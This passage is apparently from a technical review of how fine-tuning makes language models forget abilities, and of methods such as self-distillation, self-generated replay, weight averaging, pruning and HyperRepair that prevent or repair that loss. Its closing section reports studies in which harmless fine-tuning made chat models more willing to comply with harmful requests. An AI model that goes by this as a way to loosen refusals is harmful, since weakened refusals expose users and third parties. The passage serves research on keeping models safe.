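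GCD removes the generation step. Student and teacher both predict the recorded answer, token by token, but the teacher also has the full answer in its prompt and a request to repeat it:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

This makes the method fully offline, but the text is no longer in the model's own words. Instead, the teacher gives the student a softer target. At positions where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, the base model gave the recorded token an average probability of 0.10 and the teacher gave it 0.55. SFT raised this probability to 0.94, while GCD raised it to only 0.86, leaving more probability for words the base model might have used.

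On tool use, GCD scored 1.0 to 8.2 points higher than SFT across four models. The test has only 97 problems. Five training runs on each of three models gave the same ranking, but all were tested on those same problems. General ability was at most 0.8 points higher than with SFT. GCD therefore looks like a better way to learn from recorded answers, but it does little to prevent forgetting.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the on-policy method on tool use. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, below its score before training, and Qwen3-8B lost more of its instruction-following ability than it did with SFT. They tuned the on-policy learning rate only on the news questions, so a poorly chosen learning rate may partly explain these failures.

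### Models that reason at length

At first, on-policy self-distillation seemed especially useful for thinking models, which write long reasoning before they answer. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the thinking model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses only to about 4,200 tokens.

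Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found damage when they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. They tested five models on three sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem and up to about 39,000 tokens per attempt. The average percentage of correct attempts fell for every model:

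| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| Olmo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

After training, the models did as well as before or better with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, and did worse only at around 32,000. The 4,096-token cap on answers during training does not fully explain the losses. Under the same cap, Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when it learned from Qwen3-8B without a solution in the larger model's prompt, and fell to 35.0% when that prompt included the solution.

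Kaur and colleagues traced the effect to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models use when they start to reconsider. A teacher that already has the solution tends to give these words a low probability, so training makes them less likely. The trained models used them less often, even after correcting for their shorter answers. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

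A simple precaution is to switch thinking off during training and on again for the test. When Kaur and colleagues did this, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, almost the same as before training. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the same pattern. Qwen3-4B lost 8 to 11 points on each of three competitions after training with thinking on, but at most 3 after training with it off. The precaution largely preserves the model's reasoning ability, though these results do not show that the model learned much from the solutions.

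### Several tasks in sequence

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on their three tasks in turn, and it kept each skill while learning the next. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results with SDPO, a related method in which the teacher's prompt includes feedback or a correct solution. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned quickly, reaching 56.4% on mathematics after the first stage, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its score had dropped to 34.4% on mathematics, close to the 32.7% before training, and to 9.9% on tool use, from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher moved 5% towards the student at each step collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

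Part of the trouble is that a fast-changing teacher passes its random errors back to the student. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

Wang and colleagues also show why a teacher with the answer moves the student further than necessary. Let P₀ be the base model's distribution over whole answers, and P the distribution that the teacher's targets lead to. Of all distributions with the same success rate as P, let Q be the closest to P₀. Q keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers, and those of the wrong answers, as they were in the base model. Then

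$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge 0$$

A teacher with one solution in its prompt tends to favour that solution over equally good ones. The right-hand side measures the extra drift this causes. The same applies to Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher, although the experiments tested only SDPO. It is less certain how much forgetting the extra drift causes, since Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two.

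Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, reach a more favourable conclusion about self-distillation. They treat reasoning as a path through a network of states, with easy steps inside clusters of similar states and hard steps between clusters. The teacher has a hint that lists only the hard steps of a correct solution, so self-distillation changes the model only at those steps. They prove that the model keeps its success on old tasks. SFT changes the model at every step of the recorded path and pushes the probability of any old solution that conflicts with the new task towards zero.

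The result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks can conflict only at easy steps, which self-distillation leaves alone. A full solution in the teacher's prompt affects far more of the text than a list of hard steps. The experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, trained on algebra and then on probability, also used narrow hints, each changing the teacher at a single mistaken step. The model kept its algebra with self-distillation and lost much of it with SFT. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' finding that a short hint does less damage than a full solution, so it makes sense to put as little in the teacher's prompt as the task allows.

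The theory also predicts that self-distillation leaves in place some of the base model's mistakes that SFT can train away. Self-distillation also teaches the student nothing about states it never reaches by itself, which may be part of why the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment learned so little of the news.

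## Generating substitute general data from the model itself

Self-distillation and anchoring on task text constrain the model only on the task's own prompts. Preserving its behavior on other prompts requires general text, and the base model can generate a substitute. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so text sampled from it resembles its training text. Training on these samples alongside the task data is called self-generated replay.

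Marek and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Freeze a copy of the base model.
2. Give the copy only the token that marks the start of a text, and sample the rest at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Stop at a fixed length and repeat.
3. Fine-tune on the task data and the sampled text together, minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

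The replay loss is either the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text or the KL divergence from the frozen copy's predictions to those of the model in training. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start token, it generated texts that began as a clinical trial report, a history of Cinderella and a Python program.

### Why the two losses agree on average

Bansal and Sanghavi rewrite their penalty on drift, which sums over every possible string, as an average over strings x sampled from the base model:

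$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[\ln p_{\theta^*}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so minimising the KL divergence means minimising the second part, the next-token loss on text sampled from the base model. This replaces a sum over all possible strings with an average that a modest number of samples can estimate. Summing the KL divergence at each token of the sampled text gives the same expected value as the full penalty.

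The token-by-token KL penalty is less noisy than the next-token loss on sampled text. Suppose the base model gave a token a probability of 0.7 and fine-tuning has lowered it to 0.6. The KL penalty always pushes the token's logit up by 0.1. The next-token loss pushes it up by 0.4 when the sample contains that token, which happens 70% of the time, and down by 0.6 when it doesn't. The average is also 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.46, so the loss must be averaged over about 21 such positions before the noise shrinks to the size of the correction.

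On a fixed set of text, the KL penalty is zero when the model matches the base model, whatever the text is, but the next-token loss pulls the model towards any text that training reuses many times or that the base model did not generate.

### Three tests

Marek and colleagues first trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Without replay, the model lost each earlier task completely as it learned the next. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and replayed examples of the earlier tasks sampled from that copy, the forgetting disappeared. This is an easy case because the model has seen only these tasks and its samples look exactly like the old training data.

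In the second test, where LoRA led to more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the 205-million-weight model on ten million tokens of mathematical text with λ = 10. The model had been pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real pretraining text or self-generated, and using the next-token loss instead was only slightly worse. Fine-tuning without replay led to more forgetting.

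The third experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they compared the model's own samples with the public pretraining text of Olmo 3, a model from a different developer. Replaying either kind of text with a KL penalty removed almost all the forgetting, but replaying the Olmo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay.

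Public text is therefore a reasonable substitute as long as training only keeps the model's predictions on that text from changing and doesn't teach it the text. This fits the mixed results Thede and colleagues got from Tulu 3. However, the Verilog test relied on multiple-choice tests, which miss losses in free-form answers and instruction following.

### Spare capacity and learning rate

Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores two to four bits per weight. Pretraining that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget takes 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but developers use as many as 60,000 for small models meant to be cheap to run. In the experiment with English and Spanish, the model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on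 17,000 could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

With a weak penalty, every model in these experiments reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong one, the small or heavily trained models had still not reached it after 100 epochs. This suggests a rough check for a downloaded model. If the task loss stays well above what plain SFT reaches, and each reduction in λ improves learning only by increasing forgetting, the model may be close to its capacity. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, though replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

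In Marek and colleagues' experiments with six-million-weight models, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Below that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. Mixing replay text into each batch let the models train at a high rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting such a rate usually causes. Because the experiments used only these small models, a high rate on a model a thousand times larger still needs checking against the test panel.

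### Context-free text compared with other data

Bansal and Sanghavi call text sampled from the start token alone context-free synthetic data. They used the next-token loss and compared several kinds of added text on OLMo-1B, a 2024 model whose pretraining text is public. They fine-tuned it on 400,000 mathematics questions with answers. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Common sense | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K (task) |
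| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.4 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| SFT | 40.9 | 11.5 | 29.5 |
| SFT with the base model's answers to the task prompts | 43.0 | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| SFT with real pretraining text | 46.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT with context-free text | 47.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| SFT with L2 penalty | 47.4 | 18.9 | 28.4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 48.4 | 21.9 | 20.2 |

Training on the context-free text recovered most of the lost ability and barely reduced task performance. Training on the base model's answers to the task prompts worked badly because this model could not do mathematics, so its wrong answers conflicted with the right ones for the same questions.

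More surprisingly, real pretraining text did worse than synthetic text. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real text is too noisy. The comparison also favours their method, because the table reports context-free text at its best-scoring amount, half the size of the task data, while the real text was as large as the task data. With equal amounts, context-free text still scored higher, with 26.0% against 15.1% on GSM8K and 27.4% against 24.7% on the average of four general tests. Marek and colleagues found no such gap between real and self-generated text, so the result may be specific to this model or setup.

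Adding context-free text equal to 10% of the task data recovered about two thirds of the drop in the general average. Adding twice as much text as task data lowered GSM8K accuracy to 22.5%, probably because the model saw the mathematics fewer times in a fixed number of training steps. Combining context-free text with LoRA at rank 256 raised the general average by only 0.7 points and cut GSM8K accuracy from 20.2% to 11.8%.

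They also fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on about 32,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. SFT raised its average on three medical tests from 41.6% to 48.1%, and adding context-free text raised it to 52.5%. On the AIME mathematics competition, its score fell from 45.0% to 35.8% with SFT alone but rose to 51.7% with context-free text. The AIME scores come from only 120 attempts, so much of the rise above the starting score could be chance. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model lost 11 of its 97 correct answers after SFT, and adding context-free text recovered only two of them.

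The medical gain probably comes from preserving the model's self-checking. The model wrote "Wait" an average of 4.9 times per answer before training, 2.4 times after SFT, and 4.2 times after SFT with context-free text.

### What real general data is worth

Other experiments also found that mixing in real general data can improve performance on the task itself. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on four million tokens from a narrower field. Mixing in more web text during fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out text from that field as much as using up to 1.87 times the task data would have. The benefit was smallest for code, which their web text excluded.

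They then tried it on Llama models with eight billion weights. Adding public chat data to recorded examples of web navigation improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%, and adding general web text to Basque training text improved accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. They suggest, among other explanations, that general text counteracts overfitting to a small dataset. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also reports that adding some pretraining text can lower the loss on held-out task data, with the largest benefit for tasks that differ most from the pretraining text.

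Kotha and Liang did not measure retention, so their results don't conflict with the harm that Olmo text did in the Verilog test. Their results set a standard for synthetic text, which should improve performance on the task as well as protect the model's other abilities. Context-free text met that standard on the medical questions, but it neither improved nor reduced task performance on mathematics.

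### Instruction-tuned models

Sampling from the start token produces articles and code but rarely conversations, so it does little to rehearse an instruction-tuned model's ability to follow requests. Yet Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities gained in instruction tuning are the ones most at risk of being lost. Rehearsing them requires user requests, which the model may write badly because developers usually train a chat model only on the assistant's side of a conversation.

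Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, got around this with a few examples of the old data:

1. Show the original pretrained model two examples and have it write more of the same kind.
2. Replace the answers with new ones from the latest version of the model.
3. Group the results by similarity and keep those nearest the centre of each group.

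They trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in turn and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. The final average score was 19.0 without replay, 50.3 when replaying a tenth of the real old examples, and 52.2 when replaying the synthetic ones. Real prompts worked better with the model's own answers than with the original answers. Whether the model wrote the answers seems to matter more than whether it wrote the prompts.

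Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, generated general data without any examples. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a user request. They collected 100,000 requests this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every request, and all three models scored all nine answers. They added the highest-scoring answer to the training data. The final mixture was 83% general data and 17% medical questions.

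The model averaged 39.0 on four general tests before training and 39.2 after training with the generated data. When each of eight public instruction datasets replaced the generated data, the averages ranged from 35.9 to 38.8, and most of the drop was in hard mathematics. When Llama wrote a single answer to each request without an outside model, the average was 38.8, the same as with the best public dataset.

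The main comparison includes no run on the medical data alone and no medical scores. The learning rate was also only 1e-6, a rate at which forgetting is often mild. The results therefore show that self-written requests do less harm than most public datasets, but not how much forgetting the requests prevented.

A simpler option is to take requests from a public dataset and have the base model answer them. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, did this when fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, for Welsh, British culture and terminal use. The training data included 8,200 such conversations, some generated with reasoning on and some with it off. The model's score on a terminal benchmark rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, and its IFEval score did not fall with reasoning on or off. Drayson also used LoRA, a low learning rate and 15,000 examples from the model's original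 training data, so it is unclear how much the generated answers contributed.

### Abilities that the samples miss

Samples from the model, like a mixture of public text, contain few examples of rare abilities. If an ability appears in one of every 100,000 pretraining documents, a set of 40,000 samples that perfectly match the pretraining distribution has only a one in three chance of including it. Common sampling settings make this worse. For example, Bansal and Sanghavi chose each token only from the most likely ones that together had 95% of the probability, which excluded the less likely tokens.

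Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, measured the cost of missing material with invented biographies. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 100,000 people, then on 20,000 new ones, with replay making up 10% of the second stage. The table gives the percentage of facts the model reproduced exactly:

| Replay text | Old people | New people |
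| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.1 | 65.2 |
| Generated from a special token | 40.5 | 74.5 |
| Generated from snippets of the new text | 44.8 | 75.3 |
| Real biographies of half the old people | 59.7 | 82.0 |
| Real biographies of all the old people | 78.1 | 84.2 |

Replay also helped the model learn the new people, much as Kotha and Liang would predict. The last two rows use the same amount of text, so the 18-point gap between them comes from coverage. If the model recalled the half it rehearsed as well as it did in the last row, it still recalled about 41% of the facts about the other half, so replay seems to protect some knowledge that isn't in the replayed text.

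Generated text did worse than real text, partly because it was repetitive. When Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the text generated from the special token, few samples remained. The method also depends on how well the model can reproduce what it has learned. In a model with 160 million parameters, the same method raised recall of old facts only from 1.2% to 3.0%.

The snippets in the third row are the method Wang and colleagues propose. They select the parts of the new text that receive the most attention inside the model and have the base model continue from them, so that the output contains old knowledge related to the new material. The method needs no data beyond the task data. After training on a billion tokens of legal text, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 42.5% on the parts of MMLU unrelated to law. The scores were 39.3% using the special token and 23.6%, about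 chance, without replay.

A model can lose abilities close to the task even when general text preserves its other abilities. In the translation experiment by Scholz and colleagues, EWC used general instructions and preserved most of the general scores, but the model still lost nearly as much control over formality and grammatical gender as with plain SFT. Only mixing in examples of those same controls preserved them, and this did not help when the same request was worded differently. The practical solution is to list the nearby abilities that matter, write some prompts for each, and add the base model's answers to the replay set.

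### Cost

Prashant and colleagues object that synthetic replay requires generating and filtering text, depends on the quality and coverage of that text, and changes what the model trains on. Generating the text takes little work if 10% as much replay text as task data is enough, as it was for OLMo-1B. Training also takes longer. If a quarter of all steps use replay text and the task data gets as many steps as before, the total number of steps rises by a third.

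The KL penalty needs the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Storing them for ten million tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 2.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so it is usually easier to compute them during training, as with anchoring, by keeping a frozen copy of the model in memory or switching off a LoRA adapter. The next-token loss doesn't need these probabilities, so it is the less resource-intensive choice when the text comes from the base model and there is enough of it to avoid many repeats. The samples don't depend on the task, so one set can be reused for every later fine-tuning run on the same base model.

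## Recovering lost abilities after training

Sometimes people discover that a fine-tuned model has lost an ability, such as school mathematics, only after the training data or settings are gone. This can happen weeks after training, or when they download a model that another team fine-tuned. If the data and settings are still available, retraining with a gentler method is usually safer than repair, because it prevents the damage and nobody has to guess which changes caused it. Repair makes sense when nobody can repeat the training run, or when repeating it would take too much computation. Most repair methods need only the fine-tuned weights and the base weights, and they take minutes.

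### Erased or unused

A model that fails a test may have lost the ability, or it may have stopped using it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this on very small models. They trained models on children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then briefly trained them on stories with twists again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model relearned twists faster, which means that some of the ability had survived.

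In letter-counting models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting skill. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact ability a wrapper. In a related explanation from 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued that a language model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the training task. Making a prompt look less like the training data, for instance by translating it into another language, recovered some of the lost abilities.

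*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which studies the deliberate removal of knowledge, classifies forgetting as reversible if brief retraining almost restores the original score, and irreversible if a large gap remains. Retraining on the forgotten material worked fastest. Retraining on unrelated text also worked, but more slowly.

Newer experiments suggest that whether lost abilities can be recovered depends on how long fine-tuning lasted. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their own writing, but they could still interpret those rules in a text and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

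Luo and colleagues trace the slow loss to random noise in the training steps. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a push that always points the same way has moved a weight by about ηt, but random pushes partly cancel and move it by only about

$$\eta\sqrt{t}$$

Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η under a steady push and to 1/η² under noise. At three learning rates, the time until the models stopped using the rules followed the 1/η pattern, and the time until they could no longer interpret them followed the 1/η² pattern. Halving the learning rate and doubling the steps leaves the steady movement unchanged and cuts the random movement by about 30%, which is another reason to train slowly. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights also delayed or prevented the slow loss.

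In a repeat of the experiment, an eight-layer model was pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that step. Before step 100, French text restored the language immediately, while afterwards relearning was much harder. In larger models for writing code, the output failed before the representation deteriorated only in some cases, so a short run does not guarantee that an ability is intact.

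The simplest way to check whether a fine-tuned model still has an ability is to change the prompt, by adding worked examples or rephrasing the question. If the score recovers, a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem. The next check is to train the model for a few dozen steps on examples of the missing ability. Whatever the checks show, someone who still has the base model has the ability in its weights, and the problem is how to combine them with the fine-tuned weights.

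### Averaging the weights

The simplest combination is a weighted average of the two models:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for image models under the name WiSE-FT. The result is the base model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. With a LoRA adapter, averaging is the same as multiplying the adapter's output by α.

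A model halfway between the base and fine-tuned weights often keeps more than half of the task gain with less than half of the damage to general abilities. By the approximation behind EWC, the loss on general text rises with the square of the distance from the base weights, so going halfway does about a quarter of the damage. The fine-tuned model is near the lowest point of the task loss, so stopping halfway gives up about a quarter of the improvement. Both estimates assume that the losses are roughly quadratic between the two models.

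Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, report a striking example. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions (MedQA), and its score on school mathematics (GSM8K) collapsed:

| Share of fine-tuned weights, α | MedQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.1 | 93.0 |
| 0.5 | 75.4 | 85.9 |
| 1 | 75.3 | 1.1 |

With these two tests, one can choose the smallest α that lowers the task score by no more than a set limit, say one point. Here 0.5 meets that limit and recovers 92% of the lost mathematics performance. The next value to try is 0.25, which is better if MedQA stays above 74.3%. Otherwise, the search continues between 0.25 and 0.5. The fine-tuned model had probably stopped using its mathematical ability rather than lost it, because it still solved 26.4% of the harder problems in MATH-500, about half its original score.

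Averaging also worked on a model that matches images to text. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on one set of bird species, a half-and-half average raised a score on a different set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3. The score on the training species rose slightly, from 91.1 to 91.5.

Averaging can also fail to restore lost abilities, and Harmon and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it. In another study, training a Llama 3 model on WikiQA, a set of questions and candidate answers, lowered its mean score on four general tests from 62.0% to 12.4%, and averaging raised it only to 12.6%. An averaged model can even be worse than both of the models it comes from. When Abro and Tahir trained Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA, the base model scored 86.4% on a science test, the fine-tuned model 89.9%, and the averaged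 model 80.7%.

### Removing part of the change

Pruning undoes some of the weight changes and keeps the others in full, whereas averaging shrinks them all by the same proportion. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, first tried keeping only the largest changes. They could remove about 90% of the changes with little loss of task accuracy, but general ability was still poor at that point, and removing more reduced task accuracy.

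They concluded that a change does more harm when it is large compared with the original weight. Let w be a base weight, d its change, and m the average absolute value of the base weights in the same matrix. Their score is

$$S=|d|-m\,\frac{|d|}{|w|}=|d|\left(1-\frac{m}{|w|}\right)$$

The factor m puts the two terms on a similar scale. For example, if m is 0.01, a weight of 0.04 that changed by 0.0002 scores 0.00015, and a weight of 0.005 that changed by 0.0004 scores −0.0004. Pruning therefore reverses the second change first, although it is twice as large.

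The second form of the equation shows that every change to a weight smaller than average in magnitude gets a negative score. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 42% are larger than average, so keeping only the top tenth of the scores returns all the smaller weights to their base values. Huang and colleagues describe the method as keeping most of the large changes, but the formula implies this only if large changes mostly fall on large weights.

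In their own tests the method worked very well. Over eight tasks, a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights averaged 81.4% on the task after pruning, compared with 81.6% before it. Its general average was 61.1%, almost the base model's 61.3%. Abro and Tahir got very different results when they used the published pruning rate of 90% on other models. These are the accuracies on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, for models fine-tuned on it:

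| Model | Experiment | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | After pruning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | Huang and colleagues | 51.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Huang and colleagues | 55.8 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Abro and Tahir | 63.9 | 89.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Abro and Tahir | 52.1 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

In the last two rows, pruning removed the entire gain, likely in part because of the size of the original changes. Fine-tuning had cut the general average of Huang and colleagues' Llama model from 62.0% to 17.1%, so its weights had probably changed a lot, and a tenth of those changes was enough for the task. Abro and Tahir's Llama model had lost nothing on average, which suggests its weights had changed less. The pruning rate therefore has to be chosen the same way as α, by trying several values and scoring each on a task test and a general test.

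LoRA models need a much lower pruning rate. Huang and colleagues multiplied the LoRA matrices B and A and pruned the product. On a reading task, removing 3% of the changes raised the Llama model's general average from 59.5% to 62.0% and lowered the task score only from 64.8% to 64.4%. Removing 90% lowered the task score to 45.6%. Pruning also destroys the low-rank structure, so the user has to store full matrices and can no longer switch the adapter off.

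Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard, applies the singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix and keeps only the directions whose singular values are above a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median singular value, a figure from the theory of removing random noise from matrices. The idea is that the task produces a few strong directions and training noise spreads thinly over the rest, which fits Luo and colleagues' account of the slow loss.

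The method has no setting to tune. Across 14 fine-tuned models, it reversed 81% of the damage, about the same as half-and-half averaging, and kept more of fine-tuning's incidental improvements on other tests. It doesn't help with a merged LoRA adapter. A rank-16 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only 16 nonzero singular values, so the median is zero and the filter removes nothing.

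### HyperRepair

Averaging and pruning both produce one set of weights for every prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small extra network that corrects the model's output on general prompts. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the weights of this extra network. Repairing a new model takes three steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 150 general prompts, without answers, and record the average change in each layer's internal vector.
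2. Feed the direction and size of these changes to the hypernetwork, which outputs the extra network's weights.
3. Attach the extra network. It reads the fine-tuned model's internal vectors and computes a correction s, and the final internal vector h becomes

$$h' = h+\lambda(x)\,s$$

The gate λ depends on the prompt x and lies between 0 and 1. On a task prompt it should be near 0, which leaves the fine-tuned model's predictions unchanged.

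These steps take under a minute on one graphics processor and need no task data. Training the hypernetwork takes much more work. For each base model, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on other tasks and used labelled general examples to train a separate extra network to repair each one. They then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce those repairs. To use HyperRepair, someone with only task data would need a hypernetwork that somebody else had already trained for the same base model.

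They tested it on LoRA models fine-tuned for three tasks that the hypernetwork had not seen. The table gives the average over 15 general benchmarks and the three tasks:

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Forgetting-aware pruning | HyperRepair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 51.2 |

HyperRepair recovered more of the lost abilities than pruning did on both models, and it kept 99.5% of the task score. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with weight averaging.

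The benchmark scores overstate how much lost ability the repairs recovered. Tang and colleagues trained the repairs mostly on the training sets of the same 15 benchmarks, so the extra network also learned how to do those tests. After fine-tuning on a reading task, Qwen scored 59.9 on one science test, already above the base model's 51.4, and HyperRepair raised the score to 70.4. A single shared repair, made with no information about the damaged model, scored only 2.2 points lower than the tailored repairs, so the shared repair accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

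If the LoRA adapter is separate, switching it off for general prompts is simpler than using HyperRepair. HyperRepair is more useful when the fine-tuned weights are already merged and the user can't run a second model alongside them.

### What repair cannot restore

HyperRepair recovered little of some of the worst losses. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 64.0 to 28.1 after fine-tuning to classify contract clauses, and repair raised it only to 28.4. Guessing would score 25. A small correction to the final vector probably can't supply facts that the fine-tuned layers no longer retrieve.

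Averaging and pruning can recover only abilities the base model had, and only by undoing part of the training. If a model learned to answer medical questions in one word and lost the ability to explain its answers, the same weights probably control both behaviors, so recovering the explanations weakens the trained habit of answering in one word.

They also require the exact base model. Without it, the remaining option is retraining on examples of the lost ability, which works quickly only while the model still represents that ability internally. A related model can sometimes replace the missing base. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) describes copying the weights most closely tied to an ability from a sibling model, then fine-tuning briefly on about 1,500 examples per ability. The main test copied weights from a general model into a mathematics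 model that was weak at science in nine languages. Both models were built on the same pretrained weights. Copying the weights first worked substantially better than the same brief fine-tuning alone.

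## Keeping refusals, truthfulness and known facts

A fine-tuned model can pass its task test and ordinary benchmarks and still have become less reliable. Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors with FINCH, which lowers the learning rate while the loss is high. The model's average on four general tests barely changed, but its stated confidence became a much worse predictor of whether its answers were right. The four tests don't measure stated confidence, so they couldn't show this. Refusing harmful requests and recalling particular facts need their own tests for the same reason.

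### Refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models became more willing to fulfil harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing.

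Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, mostly by training a LoRA adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 examples. They gave each version 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether it complied. Compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 versions.

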